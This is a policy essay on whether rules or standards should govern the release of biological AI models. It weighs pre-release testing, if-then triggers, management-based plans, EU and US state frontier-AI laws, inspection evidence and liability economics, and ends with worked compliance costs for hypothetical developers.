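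A rule can easily contain an unstated standard. One of their sample rules, for example, requires a developer to evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The timing is fixed, so an inspector could easily tell whether any evaluation took place. It is harder to judge whether the evaluation was good enough, and a developer that ran one weak test could claim to have complied.

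Duties can become less specific over time. US nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants but moved towards broader ones from the 1990s, because the detailed requirements were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues caution that nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry, because the US military had developed the technology, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators.

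### Do the assumptions hold for biological models?

The proposal rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if some of these do not hold. They had a handful of rich companies in mind and did not claim that the same regime would suit every AI developer. Anderljung also co-wrote a later proposal for the UK, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). *From Turing to Tomorrow* recommends a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI and lists defences against the risks of biological design tools separately.

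**Risks are poorly understood and change quickly.** This is largely true of biological models. After years of work, scientists and officials understand fairly well which changes to a pathogen would be most worrying, such as making it spread more easily. They know much less about how much a given model would help someone make such a change.

Safety practices are still new. Pannu and colleagues report that the AI industry has no common approach to evaluating biological models for risk. A group of developers has signed a voluntary statement, Responsible AI x Biodesign, but its commitment on evaluation is partly to develop the methods. The signatories also commit to buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, which is already specific enough to become a rule.

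Rules about safeguards inside the model are riskier. Jason McLellan, a structural biologist, told a US National Academies committee that expert vaccine researchers had been barred from using AlphaFold 3's hosted service for work on mpox. The developers had planned to block the design of certain viral sequences. They let the researchers in after several weeks. A statute that required every developer to block those sequences would have been over-inclusive in the same way, and the developers might have had no power to make an exception. Leaving dangerous data out of training can also make a model worse at designing vaccines.

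Schuett and colleagues argue that AI developers are best placed to invent safety practices because they employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay them well and give them unrestricted access to the models. They cite OpenAI's development of a widely used method for training models on human feedback. The argument is much weaker for biological models because, as Bloomfield and colleagues also point out, many of their developers lack expertise in biosecurity.

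Outsiders also have better access to many biological models than to commercial chatbots. Evo 2 is fully public, so a government scientist or a rival university can study it as freely as its developers can. Outside researchers have already shown that they are good at elicitation by training Evo and Evo 2 further on human viruses. Schuett and colleagues' view that a company's own staff are uniquely placed to draw out a model's abilities may be right for a chatbot whose inner workings are secret, but it looks wrong for an open DNA model. Outsiders would still need a copy before publication for their findings to influence the release.

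Still, some developers have contributed a good deal. Evo's team thought of leaving some viruses out of the training data, and three of the people who wrote the 2024 proposal with Bloomfield had also worked on the Evo paper. The useful expertise seems to belong to mixed groups of biologists, security specialists and programmers, only some of whom build models.

**Developers' interests differ from the public's.** Schuett and colleagues focus on market pressure, which university researchers feel less. But Bloomfield and colleagues describe a pressure to publish quickly, and publishing weights is normal in academic work. Schuett and colleagues are unsure whether conflicting interests favour rules or standards, because a company may interpret a standard too generously or exploit gaps in a rule. In a university group, the more likely problem is that nobody has thought about misuse. As Posner points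 out, some people will read a rule but won't investigate what a standard requires, which favours giving these groups a short list of definite duties.

Regulators have part of the knowledge they need to write rules for biological AI models. Governments have long employed people who study biological weapons, so in this respect biology is closer to nuclear power than to chatbots. But writing the rules also requires knowing how models are trained, and an expert on anthrax may know nothing about that.

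Judging precautions may be easier for a regulator than designing them when a company's safety team submits a thorough case. If a doctoral student submits an incomplete one, the regulator has to find the missing risks before it can judge the precautions, and that is most of the work of designing them. It would also have to repeat the work for each laboratory that made the same omission.

Schuett and colleagues argue that developers can cope with uncertainty about the law because the companies are large, with millions of customers and market values in the billions. Google DeepMind fits that description, and its safety framework already covers biosecurity evaluations. But a university group on a three-year grant may have no lawyer who understands the subject, and the researcher who trained the model may have left by the time an official answers its questions.

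The strongest argument for standards is therefore that nobody knows much about how to release these models safely. Arguments that rely on the developer's own knowledge and money are weak. Schuett and colleagues name three conditions under which rules would be preferable: good safety measures exist, people other than the developers can devise them, and legal certainty is a key aim. Biological models often meet the second condition, and small developers have a strong interest in legal certainty, but good safety measures do not yet exist.

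### Tests before release

Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the law should require an independent evaluation before release, overseen by a public authority. They observed that society does not rely on scientists' voluntary ethics alone to protect people in medical trials or to keep live Ebola virus contained. In the US, Congress would give a federal agency authority over a narrow class of advanced biological models. The agency would have each model evaluated and could impose safety measures if the results showed they were needed. Private companies would have the same duty as federally funded laboratories.

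The agency would work with specialists in machine learning, infectious disease, ethics and biosecurity to build a set of tests and update it often. The tests would check whether a model could plausibly help make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent, or better able to evade immunity and treatment. Officials would decide in advance how large an increase in capability counts as meaningful. Where possible, the tests would be automated so that every developer got the same treatment and a quick answer.

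For the developer this is close to a set of rules, because it must submit the model and wait. It does not have to understand how terrorists think or decide what "acceptable risk" means. The agency has more discretion after the tests. It could leave the model unrestricted, limit who may have it, or require that users reach it only through a hosted service. Bloomfield and colleagues want officials to choose among these with a presumption in favour of openness, so a model with ambiguous results would probably be released in full. Someone who worries mainly that open weights can't be recalled might want a presumption against releasing them, and keep the presumption of openness for hosted services, which the developer can shut down.

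Schuett and colleagues would object that fixed tests soon become obsolete, and that a poor test may be worse than none if passing it reassures everybody. Frequent updates would solve only part of this problem, because in 2024 there was no agreed set of tests and the agency would first have had to design and validate one. Congress could still have immediately created a duty to submit models and left the tests to the agency. Developers would then have faced a rule, while officials applied a standard until they were ready to set a pass mark.

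Both proposals call for outside evaluators and let officials intervene. They differ mainly on who should first try to define what is safe. It makes sense for a company with a large safety team to try first. The university groups are not equipped to look for risks, so an official evaluation would probably find more of them and require less work from the groups.

The US could have started regulating releases on its own. Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications on biological models and found that 58% had at least one author in the US, as did 18 of the 20 models trained with the most compute. These figures are from 2024 and are based on authors' locations, so they don't show that US law would have applied to every release.

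### If this happens, then do that

A government can also decide now which events should prompt it to act later. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), by a US expert committee, recommends an "if-then" strategy of this kind. If somebody collects a certain dataset, officials watch for the capability it might make possible, and if that capability appears, they watch for particular outputs. For example, if researchers reliably link viral genomes to data on how outbreaks spread, officials should check for new models that predict transmissibility and could help design new threats.

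The committee starts with data because a model's training data usually has to exist before the model can be built. AlphaFold was trained on about 200,000 protein structures from a public archive, and anyone following the archive could have seen it grow.

The committee also thought that the greatest dangers had not yet arrived. Existing tools could design toxins, but these would probably cause only local harm. Some tools might model particular features linked to virulence, though a shortage of data limited them. The committee found no tool that could design a virus from scratch and knew of no dataset that could train one. Broad restrictions would therefore have burdened useful research to guard against a capability that might be years away.

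An if-then strategy looks like a rule, and the committee wants measurable thresholds that trigger an assessment when a capability passes them, but its examples are looser. One calls for an assessment of bioweapons risk if a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus". A phage is a virus, and just under 6% of the phages that Evo 2's developers designed and tested could replicate. One official might say that a method which fails 94% of the time is not predictable, while another might say it is predictable enough, because anyone who can test 50 designs can expect two or three to work. A fixed percentage would settle the disagreement, but somebody would have to justify the number, and phages may be the wrong thing to count because they kill only bacteria.

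When a model crosses a threshold, officials then assess it under another standard. The National Academies committee asks them to consider how easy the technology is to use, how suitable the result would be as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and how well society could limit the damage. The committee gives no formula for combining these four factors.

The recommendation is addressed to the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed), so it gives developers no duties. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a sympathetic commentary, praises it as a pragmatic approach to regulation, but the agencies could follow it fully without regulating anyone. *From capability uplift to capability governance* brings it closer to a duty by adding a response to each event. For instance, if models become good at predicting microbes' traits from their genomes, evaluators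 would ask whether this ability extends to virulence or immune escape. The response would include testing in a closed environment and weighing benefits against risks before broad release.

A legislature could go further and write dormant duties into a statute, so that compulsory testing begins only when a named dataset or capability exists. This would give Schuett and colleagues' gradual move towards rules something like a timetable. The trigger has to come before anyone publishes a model with the dangerous capability, because after that other people will have copies. A trigger based on new data, or on tests of unreleased models, would leave time to act.

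### Plans that developers write for themselves

In management-based regulation, the law requires a firm to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow it. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes Not Guardrails*, recommend this for AI in general. They compare it to a leash, which lets a dog explore as long as a person keeps a firm grip on the handle, and they compare fixed prescriptions to guardrails. *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a news release from the paper's publisher, the Society for Risk Analysis, gives the variety of AI as a reason for preferring the leash.

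Coglianese had developed the idea with David Lazer in a 2003 article, *Management-Based Regulation*, which used food safety as one of its main examples. A fish processor and a juice factory face different hazards, so an official can't easily give both the same instructions. Instead, each company identifies where contamination could occur, sets limits at those points, monitors them, corrects failures and keeps records. Inspectors check the plan and whether the company follows it. Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach most useful where firms differ widely and regulators can't easily measure the result they want.

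Biological models meet both conditions. A tool that designs enzymes needs different precautions from one that predicts immune escape, and a regulator cannot measure a developer's success by counting prevented pandemics. The US select agent programme already takes a similar approach to laboratories, requiring security and biosafety plans suited to each site.

A regime that requires developers to write and follow an adequate plan contains both rules and standards. The duty to have a written plan is a rule, which an inspector can check by asking to see the document, while the duty to make the plan adequate is a standard. The duty to follow the plan is only as definite as the developer's wording. A laboratory that promises not to publish weights if its model scores above 0.6 on a named test has made a rule for itself. One that promises "appropriate steps" has promised very little, and cautious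 lawyers may advise all their clients to use such vague wording for that reason.

If developers write their own plans for managing risk, the regulator must be able to reject vague ones. University groups would also need help, because a team that can't recognise a biosecurity risk will leave it out of its plan. The regulator could publish a template plan for common types of tool and treat any group that adopts it as having complied. This safe harbour would suit developers who want specific instructions, and a company with better ideas could still write its own plan.

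### What the EU, California and New York require

Coglianese and Crum note that some early AI regulation already has management-based elements. The main duties for frontier developers in Europe and two large American states are management-based. These duties all address biological weapons, but they are written for general-purpose AI and barely cover specialised biological models.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk and commits signatories to adopting a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, a standard whose content will change as the field does. Each developer sets its own levels of risk and decides in advance which it will accept. The Code also has rules, including deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious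 incidents, depending on the harm. Outside evaluators normally examine the model, and the AI Office can challenge the developer's choices. The EU's Court of Justice is the final interpreter of the Act.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also of 2025, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. These four requirements are rules. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies precautions and uses outside assessors, but the Act does not set the thresholds or specify which precautions are enough. No agency approves the framework in advance. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own commitments, and a court would then have to interpret what the company wrote. Developers therefore have unusual control over the content of their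 duties, and they can comply more easily if they commit to less.

New York nearly adopted a broader standard. Its RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Later amendments dropped that ban and made the law similar to California's. But New York gives developers less time to report incidents and puts an office in its Department of Financial Services in charge of oversight.

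| | Main rules | Main standards | Who gives the standards their meaning | Does it reach specialised biological models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days; give the AI Office the safety framework | A "state-of-the-art" framework; acceptable risk | Developer first, then outside evaluators and the AI Office; finally the Court of Justice | Only if the model counts as general-purpose and as a systemic risk |
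| California | Publish a framework and review it yearly; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Suitable thresholds and precautions | Developer; a court if the attorney general sues | Not at present |
| New York (from January 2027) | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Suitable thresholds and precautions | Developer, under the new office's oversight; a court if the state sues | Not at present |

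Both state laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the largest ESM3 model was trained with far fewer. The laws also require a model to be general in its training data, outputs and uses, which a DNA model might not be at any size. The duty to publish a framework applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law therefore does not cover a small model that designs viral proteins, although its definition of catastrophic risk includes a chatbot giving expert help with a biological weapon.

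These laws would not suit biology even if their compute threshold were lowered. A university group covered by them would have to write a framework, choose its own thresholds and judge its own precautions, which are the tasks it is least able to do. A duty to submit its model to an official evaluator, with a template plan for the precautions that follow, would serve it better.

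## Which gives a developer more legal certainty?

A rule usually gives a developer more certainty than a standard about whether a law covers its model. It may still leave the developer unsure what to do next, and two officials may still decide the same case differently. A law can provide one of these kinds of certainty without the others.

A laboratory may know from a compute threshold that it must "evaluate" its model, but not how much testing that requires. If the regulator replaced the word with a list of 200 named tests, the laboratory would know exactly what to do. But if inspectors had time to check only 20 of them, the outcome might depend on which 20 they picked.

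### Nursing homes in Australia and the United States

*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared how inspectors enforced nursing home law in the US and Australia. Australia adopted 31 broad standards in 1987, after a series of scandals. One called for a "homelike environment" and another for staff to respect residents' dignity. Critics called them "motherhood statements", and Braithwaite and Braithwaite at first agreed. In the US, owners complained that inspections were inconsistent and consumer groups complained that vague requirements were unenforceable, so officials kept splitting broad requirements into narrower ones. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal requirements, and state regulations brought the total to over a thousand for most inspectors.

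To measure consistency in Australia, the researchers placed an experienced nurse in each of 50 homes alongside the government's team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team separately rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The reliability of a home's total score, where 1 means perfect consistency, was 0.93, rising to 0.96 after the nurse and the team compared notes. Even for "homelike environment", they gave the same rating in 88% of homes. The agreement wasn't due to nearly every home passing, since fewer than half of the homes met 12 of the 31 standards.

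American studies that sent two teams to the same homes had found much less agreement. In a Wisconsin project, state and federal teams cited 437 deficiencies in 20 homes, and only 8% were in both teams' reports. In Tennessee, a second team cited 25% of the regulations that the official team had cited. The highest agreement was 58%, in a study where both teams visited at the same time.

These percentages can't be compared directly with 0.93, because they measure something different. Two teams can give a home the same total while disagreeing about its faults. If the Wisconsin teams had each checked 500 requirements in all 20 homes, they would have made 10,000 pairs of ratings and disagreed on about 400, which is 96% agreement. But that figure would overstate the reliability of the American system. Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched team leaders mark requirements as met without reading them.

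Researchers observed 103 nursing-home inspections in the United States and Australia. Their observations are probably better evidence than the statistics. American inspectors couldn't keep hundreds of requirements in mind, so they formed an impression of what was wrong and then searched for a regulation to cite. The same fault could therefore produce one citation, several or none. Lawmakers had added detail to limit inspectors' discretion, but it had the opposite effect. Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards one by one and had to explain each rating to the home.

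Inspectors can agree with each other and still be wrong. American inspectors often found that staff made errors with 10% or more of medications. Australian inspectors consistently missed this problem on their initial visits because none of them looked for it. Similarly, two evaluators of a DNA model could agree that it is harmless because neither tried training it further on viruses.

This evidence may apply only partly to AI. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that their hypothesis may be false, since all the studies were small and flawed, and they suspect that inspectors in different Australian states would disagree. The two systems also differed in the number of requirements as well as in how vague they were, so the comparison is stronger evidence against a thousand detailed rules than against a single compute threshold. Part of the Wisconsin project supports this reading, since average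 reliability was 0.78 when professionals rated homes on only 11 criteria.

Industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the Australian standards, and 93% of the country's directors of nursing had attended a course on what they meant. In Kaplow's terms, much of the standards' content was settled before an inspector arrived, so they were less like pure standards than their wording suggests. Inspectors could also ask residents whether a home felt homelike. Developers of biological models come from several fields with no common training in biosecurity, and an evaluator has nobody comparable to the residents to ask. A regulator could copy the courses and the discussions, but building the same shared understanding would take some years and a fair number of cases.

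### Too much precaution, or too little

Uncertainty about a standard can also lead people to take too little care or too much. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, model someone who must choose how much risk to take before knowing how much a court will allow. Taking less risk reduces the damages she would owe if held liable, but she might escape liability anyway, which weakens that incentive and pushes her towards too little care. Taking less risk also makes her less likely to be held liable at all, which pushes her towards too much care.

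Let x be the amount of risk she takes and x* the amount that would be best for society. Which way she leans at x* depends on the sign of

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

Here L is the expected harm to others and F is the probability that a court holds her liable. L′ and F′ are the rates at which these rise as she takes more risk. She gains by taking more risk than x* if the result is positive, and less if it is negative.

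In an invented example, a developer can spend $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 or $40,000 on precautions before releasing a model, and it pays for all the expected harm if it is liable. In the column where care improves the odds, its chance of being liable at those four spending levels is 100%, 90%, 50% and 10%. In the last column, the chance is 50% whatever it spends. The table's dollar figures are in thousands.

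| Spending on precautions | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost if the law clearly requires 30 | Developer's cost if care improves the odds | Developer's cost if liability is a toss-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 60 |
| 20 | 56 | 76 | 76 | 70.4 | **48** |
| 30 | 44 | **74** | **30** | 52 | 52 |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 | **44** | 60 |

The lowest cost in each column is in bold. The best amount for society is $30,000, which is what the developer spends under a clear requirement. When more care lowers the chance of liability, the developer spends $40,000, because the last $10,000 reduces the harm by only $4,000 but cuts its chance of paying from 50% to 10%. When the chance of liability is 50% whatever the developer spends, it spends $20,000. In both uncertain cases, a developer that spent $30,000 would have a 50% chance of being liable, so knowing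 how often courts err is not enough to predict whether developers will spend too much or too little.

Uncertainty about a legal standard can lead people to take excessive precautions because narrowly missing the standard makes them pay for all the harm. Calfee and Craswell find that if a liable person pays only for the extra harm caused by falling short, uncertainty leads only to too little care. Prior review of biological models would probably encourage too much care, since a developer that narrowly fails can't release its model at all. To be safe, it might remove all viruses from its training data, even if the model was meant for designing vaccines. The reasoning about liability also assumes that the developer can pay. A laboratory with few assets would lean towards less care, for the reasons Shavell gives.

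According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), which summarises a paper of the same name, more uncertainty harms businesses when regulators are more likely to pursue larger violations. In the paper, Baker and Raskolnikov remark that large, well-advised companies will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. Kaplow's model counts the cost of legal advice, but uncertainty may also lead a developer to take precautions it doesn't need.

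### How people read a vague law

Real developers and judges don't calculate as neatly as the economic comparison of rules and standards assumes. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) adds findings from psychology to that comparison. Cautious people stay well inside a vague limit, but people also tend to interpret ambiguous facts in their own favour. In one set of experiments, participants who played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit each thought the same facts favoured their own side. A developer who wants to publish may honestly believe that its precautions are reasonable and feel no uncertainty until an official disagrees.

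Judges are prone to hindsight bias. People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, and even experienced decision-makers find this hard to avoid. Korobkin therefore expects courts to apply standards too harshly after an accident. If someone used a published model in an attack, a judge might well find the release unreasonable even if most experts would have approved it at the time. An official who reviews the model before release can't make this mistake, because nothing has happened yet. This is a strong reason to apply a standard such as "unreasonable risk" before release.

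Some standards are easy to follow because, as Korobkin points out, a company may find it cheaper to do what others in its trade do than to learn a complex rule. That would help developers of biological models only once they had common safety practices, which they mostly lack. Korobkin declines to say whether rules or standards are better overall, because some biases favor rules, others favor standards, and nobody has shown which are stronger.

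*Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) reports experiments in which rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when participants knew nothing about how others behaved. The form of the law mattered only in combination with social norms, and a norm of breaking the law had much more influence than a norm of obeying it. A second study found a similar relationship between ambiguity and self-interest. *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023) describes ambiguous rules as leaving "wiggle room" that people use for their own benefit. None of the participants in these studies was deciding whether to publish a model. Still, many developers of biological models already publish openly, so a vague duty to hold back risky models would go against an established habit.

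### Disputed words in biosecurity

Biosecurity officials have worked with vague wording for years. The US research policies of 2012 and 2017 applied to experiments "reasonably anticipated" to have certain dangerous results. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the lack of any criteria for judging what researchers could reasonably anticipate, according to Godbold, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) in *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification using annotated sequences*.

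Scientists have disagreed about whether a result was foreseeable even after seeing it. In 2001, Australian researchers added a gene for an immune-signalling protein to mousepox, a virus that infects mice. The new virus killed 60% of the vaccinated mice. The researchers called this "totally unexpected", but others later argued that earlier studies had fully predicted a more virulent virus. The critics may be right, but they knew how the experiment had turned out, so hindsight may have biased them.

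Officials have had the same trouble. NIH decided that the 2017 policy did not cover a project by the research organisation EcoHealth Alliance to modify coronaviruses, because it did not expect the work to make the viruses more transmissible or virulent in humans. Godbold and colleagues report that the resulting viruses were more virulent than the original strain in animals altered to resemble humans, and that NIH faced criticism. The US defence research agency DARPA rejected a proposal from the same organisation for similar work. The agencies were considering different proposals, so their decisions may have been consistent, but an applicant could hardly have predicted both from the words "reasonably anticipated".

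The US changed the wording in 2026, but a researcher must still predict whether a dangerous outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood". The proposed data levels for training AI models still use the old phrase. A developer who plans to combine several viral datasets might therefore have to guess what a model could learn from them together, which is probably harder than predicting the result of one experiment.

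Export controls cover genetic material that could "endow or enhance" pathogenicity, and Millett and colleagues cite this phrase as another whose practical meaning people dispute. Godbold and colleagues collected thousands of sequences that would probably make another microbe more harmful, but researchers had tested only about 100 of them by moving the sequence into a different microbe and demonstrating a similar harmful function. An official who demanded a demonstration would therefore control far fewer sequences than one who accepted a probable effect. Godbold and colleagues propose labelling sequences by function, for example "suppress host immune signaling", so that researchers and regulators can look up the labels. This would make the wording more predictable, but the labels could cover a great deal. At least 24 of the roughly 27 proteins in the COVID-19 virus come from sequences that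 Godbold and colleagues consider worrying.

A list can be unclear too. The export-control entry for "SARS-related coronaviruses" looks like a rule, but exporters couldn't tell from the name alone whether officials meant to restrict the COVID-19 virus. The EU's guidelines on general-purpose models have a similar weakness because they combine a precise compute threshold with the word "language", whose meaning is disputed.

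A list can be clear and still mistaken. When Millett and colleagues wrote, the select agent list named only two kinds of influenza A virus and left out H2N2, which has already caused a pandemic. A researcher who wanted to make H2N2 more transmissible could be certain that the enhanced federal oversight did not apply.

### Fair notice

US constitutional law requires a minimum level of legal certainty. Under the doctrine of fair notice, the government may not punish someone under a law so vague that ordinary people have to guess what it means. Courts also worry that a vague law lets officials enforce it arbitrarily.

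In the 1990s, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars. It used a standard instead, requiring drivers to go at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. A police officer ticketed a man for driving at 85 miles per hour but gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. In *State v. Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck the law down as too vague, and the legislature then adopted a numerical limit. Courts elsewhere have generally accepted similar wording, so a standard isn't unconstitutional just because people disagree about how to apply it.

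Courts are more tolerant of vague laws that regulate businesses, partly because a business can ask the regulator what the law means. But an agency can't always fine a business based on its own interpretation of a rule. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the environmental agency's interpretation of its rules on disposing of toxic chemicals but cancelled the company's fine, because the company could not have worked out that interpretation from the text. Different parts of the agency had also disagreed about it. These were technical regulations, so the case shows that detailed wording doesn't guarantee fair notice.

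The hotel company in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) was in a position closer to a software developer's. After hackers repeatedly broke into its computers, the Federal Trade Commission sued it under a law against "unfair" business practices. The company objected that nobody had told it which security measures the law required. The appeals court held that it had fair notice because the law calls for weighing costs against benefits, and noted that the agency had published security advice and earlier complaints.

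A developer fined for publishing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" could argue that it had no fair notice of what the standard prohibited. That defence would probably be weak if the regulator had issued guidance, and stronger if officials had contradicted one another. Fair notice matters less when the regulator refuses permission before release, because it isn't punishing the developer for something already done. But the developer could still have spent two years training a model it can't publish.

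### Guidance, advance rulings and safe harbours

A regulator can make a standard much more predictable without replacing it. According to a review of regulatory approaches published by the UK government, pure systems of goals or rules are rare, and governments often combine goals with non-binding guidelines and safe harbours. The review also reports that few researchers have systematically studied how the two approaches work, so the case for any particular mixture rests largely on reasoning from examples.

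The simplest addition to a standard is guidance, which for biological models could consist of worked cases. The regulator might explain why a hypothetical enzyme-design tool trained without viral proteins could be published with open weights, and why a model trained to predict immune escape should stay on a hosted service. Developers with similar models could reason from these cases, and two officials in the same office would be more likely to give the same answer. Guidance does not usually bind a court, however, and an unusual model may resemble none of the cases.

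With an advance ruling, a developer describes its plans and gets an official answer before acting. US taxpayers can ask the Internal Revenue Service for a private letter ruling on a planned transaction, and exporters can ask the Commerce Department how it classifies a product. A model developer could submit its planned training data, model size and form of release before paying for the training. The office might reply that it would accept publication of the weights if the finished model scored below a given level on a named test. This answer would give the developer all three kinds of certainty, provided the developer had described its plans accurately and did not later change the data.

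Other developers gain little from a ruling they can't see or rely on. The select agent programme already has this problem with weakened strains. Millett and colleagues point out that the programme has no clear guidelines for excluding such strains automatically, so each laboratory has to apply and wait.

A safe harbour lists steps that a developer can take to comply with a standard, so the developer doesn't have to ask whether it has met the standard. US medical privacy rules are a good model, because they give hospitals two ways to prepare records for sharing. A qualified expert can determine that the risk of someone identifying a patient is very small, which is a standard. Or the hospital can remove 18 listed types of information, such as names and telephone numbers. This second option is close to a rule, but the hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information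 could identify someone.

A law on biological models could work the same way. A developer would have to show that release posed no unreasonable risk, but it would automatically meet that standard if it left listed families of viruses out of the training data, ran specified tests and published the results. A company that needed viral data for vaccine research could instead make its own case to the regulator under the general standard.

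The list would have the usual faults of a rule. Evo 2 might well have qualified, and the safe harbour would then have protected the release of a model that others later trained on human viruses. The regulator could deny protection to developers who knew that further training would make their model dangerous, and could also require tests on a copy that had been given such training. The knowledge condition would bring back some uncertainty, because a court would have to decide what the developer knew. The tests would be more definite but would cost more. Some developers might also treat the safe harbour as compulsory. If the list excludes viral data, a cautious laboratory may drop a lawful vaccine project rather than argue for it with an official.

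## What would each approach require of a developer, and at what cost?

A fixed rule mostly requires a developer to fill in forms and run tests, while a standard requires it to make a judgement and defend it. Which costs more depends a good deal on the developer, so this section follows three hypothetical developers through a release under each kind of law.

The rule in this example covers any model trained mainly on biological data with more than 10²³ operations, including those used to train any model the developer started from. The developer must notify a regulator before training, run the regulator's tests on the finished model, submit the results and wait 60 days before release. If the score exceeds a fixed limit, the developer may offer the model only as a hosted service.

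Under the standard, a developer must take reasonable precautions before releasing any model that poses a significant risk of misuse. The developer must decide for itself whether its model poses such a risk and write down its reasons. If the risk is significant, an official reviews the precautions before release and can ask for more.

### A university group publishing a DNA model

Four researchers want to publish the weights of a DNA model alongside a journal article. The model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion letters of DNA from crop plants and soil bacteria. At six operations per parameter per letter, training took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, which is just above the threshold.

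| Step | Under the rule | Under the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Check coverage | A student calculates the compute from the project plan. | The lead researcher asks whether anyone could misuse a model of plants and soil bacteria. |
| Before training | The group notifies the regulator. | The group has no fixed duty, though problems are cheaper to fix now. |
| Test or assess | The student runs the regulator's tests. | An outside biosecurity expert looks at the model and its data. |
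| Get a decision | The group sends in the results and waits 60 days. | The group decides that the risk is low, so it needs no approval. |
| Keep records | The group keeps its training log and test results. | The group keeps its written reasons in case an official disagrees. |

The rule mainly requires skills the group already has, since people who can train a DNA model can also count its operations and run a test program. The 60-day delay is predictable, so the group can wait it out while the journal reviews the article.

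Meeting the standard might take fewer hours than following the rule, but a biosecurity expert has to do some of the work, and the group could wait months for one. The lead researcher could instead write a one-page justification herself, which would be quick and probably right about soil bacteria. A group with a riskier model might do the same and reach the wrong conclusion.

### A company offering a protein-design model as a hosted service

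A company sells access to a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion amino acids. Training took 9 × 10²¹ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The model's designs work in laboratory tests, including some that look like no natural protein. The company's customers want enzymes and antibodies, but somebody might use the model to design a toxin.

| Step | Under the rule | Under the standard |
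|---|---|---|
| Check coverage | An engineer calculates the compute and files the result. | A biosecurity scientist works out which harmful designs the model could produce. |
| Choose precautions | The company has no duty. | Engineers build user checks, filters and a log of requests. A lawyer drafts the terms of use. |
| Get a decision | The company has no duty. | An official reviews the precautions and may ask for more. |
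| After release | An engineer repeats the calculation for each new version. | Staff investigate suspicious requests, keep the logs and decide whether new versions need another review. |

Complying with the rule takes this company perhaps an hour, even though its model may be more dangerous than the university's. The standard requires more work from it than from either of the other developers, and that work continues as long as the service runs. The exchange with the official causes delay, because it might always be reasonable to add one more filter. But the official could let the company start with a few customers it already knows, since the company can switch off their access if something goes wrong.

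### A small team further training an open model

A three-person start-up downloads an open DNA model and trains it further on the genomes of adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. Some patients are already immune to these viruses, so the team wants to design variants that escape that immunity. It plans to publish the new weights.

| Step | Under the rule | Under the standard |
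|---|---|---|
| Check coverage | The team looks up the original model's compute. It is above the line, so the new version is too. | A virologist considers whether the model's new ability might extend to dangerous viruses. |
| Test or assess | A programmer runs the regulator's tests. | The virologist tries the model on other viruses and compares it with the original. |
| Get a decision | The team waits 60 days. | An official reviews the team's case. |
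| After release | The team repeats the process for each new version. | The team keeps the comparison and reconsiders if it adds new kinds of data. |

Here even the compute calculation depends on someone else's figure, and the dispute over ESM3 showed that published figures can conflict. If the law counted only the new training, the team would have no duties.

The fixed wait is hardest on this team. If the team retrains the model every month, two newer versions will exist by the time it is allowed to release the first. Under the standard, an official could approve a series of versions trained on the same kind of data. But the team would have to hire the virologist, and it could not rely on the original developer's assessment because further training has changed the model.

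### What the official estimates cover

The US Commerce Department estimated the cost of a similar reporting duty in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). A company planning to use more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run within six months, or to acquire a very large computing cluster, would have notified the department each quarter. The department would have sent questions about the company's safety tests, its cybersecurity and who held the model weights. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything unclear. After stopping such work, it would have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

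The department put the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or a little over eight weeks of full-time work for one person. The estimate covers completing the survey, so it does not appear to include time spent running safety tests.

The proposal gave no estimate for biological models and left those above 10²³ operations to a separate survey. The department concluded that small organisations would be little affected, because only well-resourced technology companies could reach 10²⁶ operations. That reasoning does not apply to a threshold a thousand times lower. The hypothetical university group crosses the lower threshold, and the proposal's definition of "company" was broad enough to include academic institutions.

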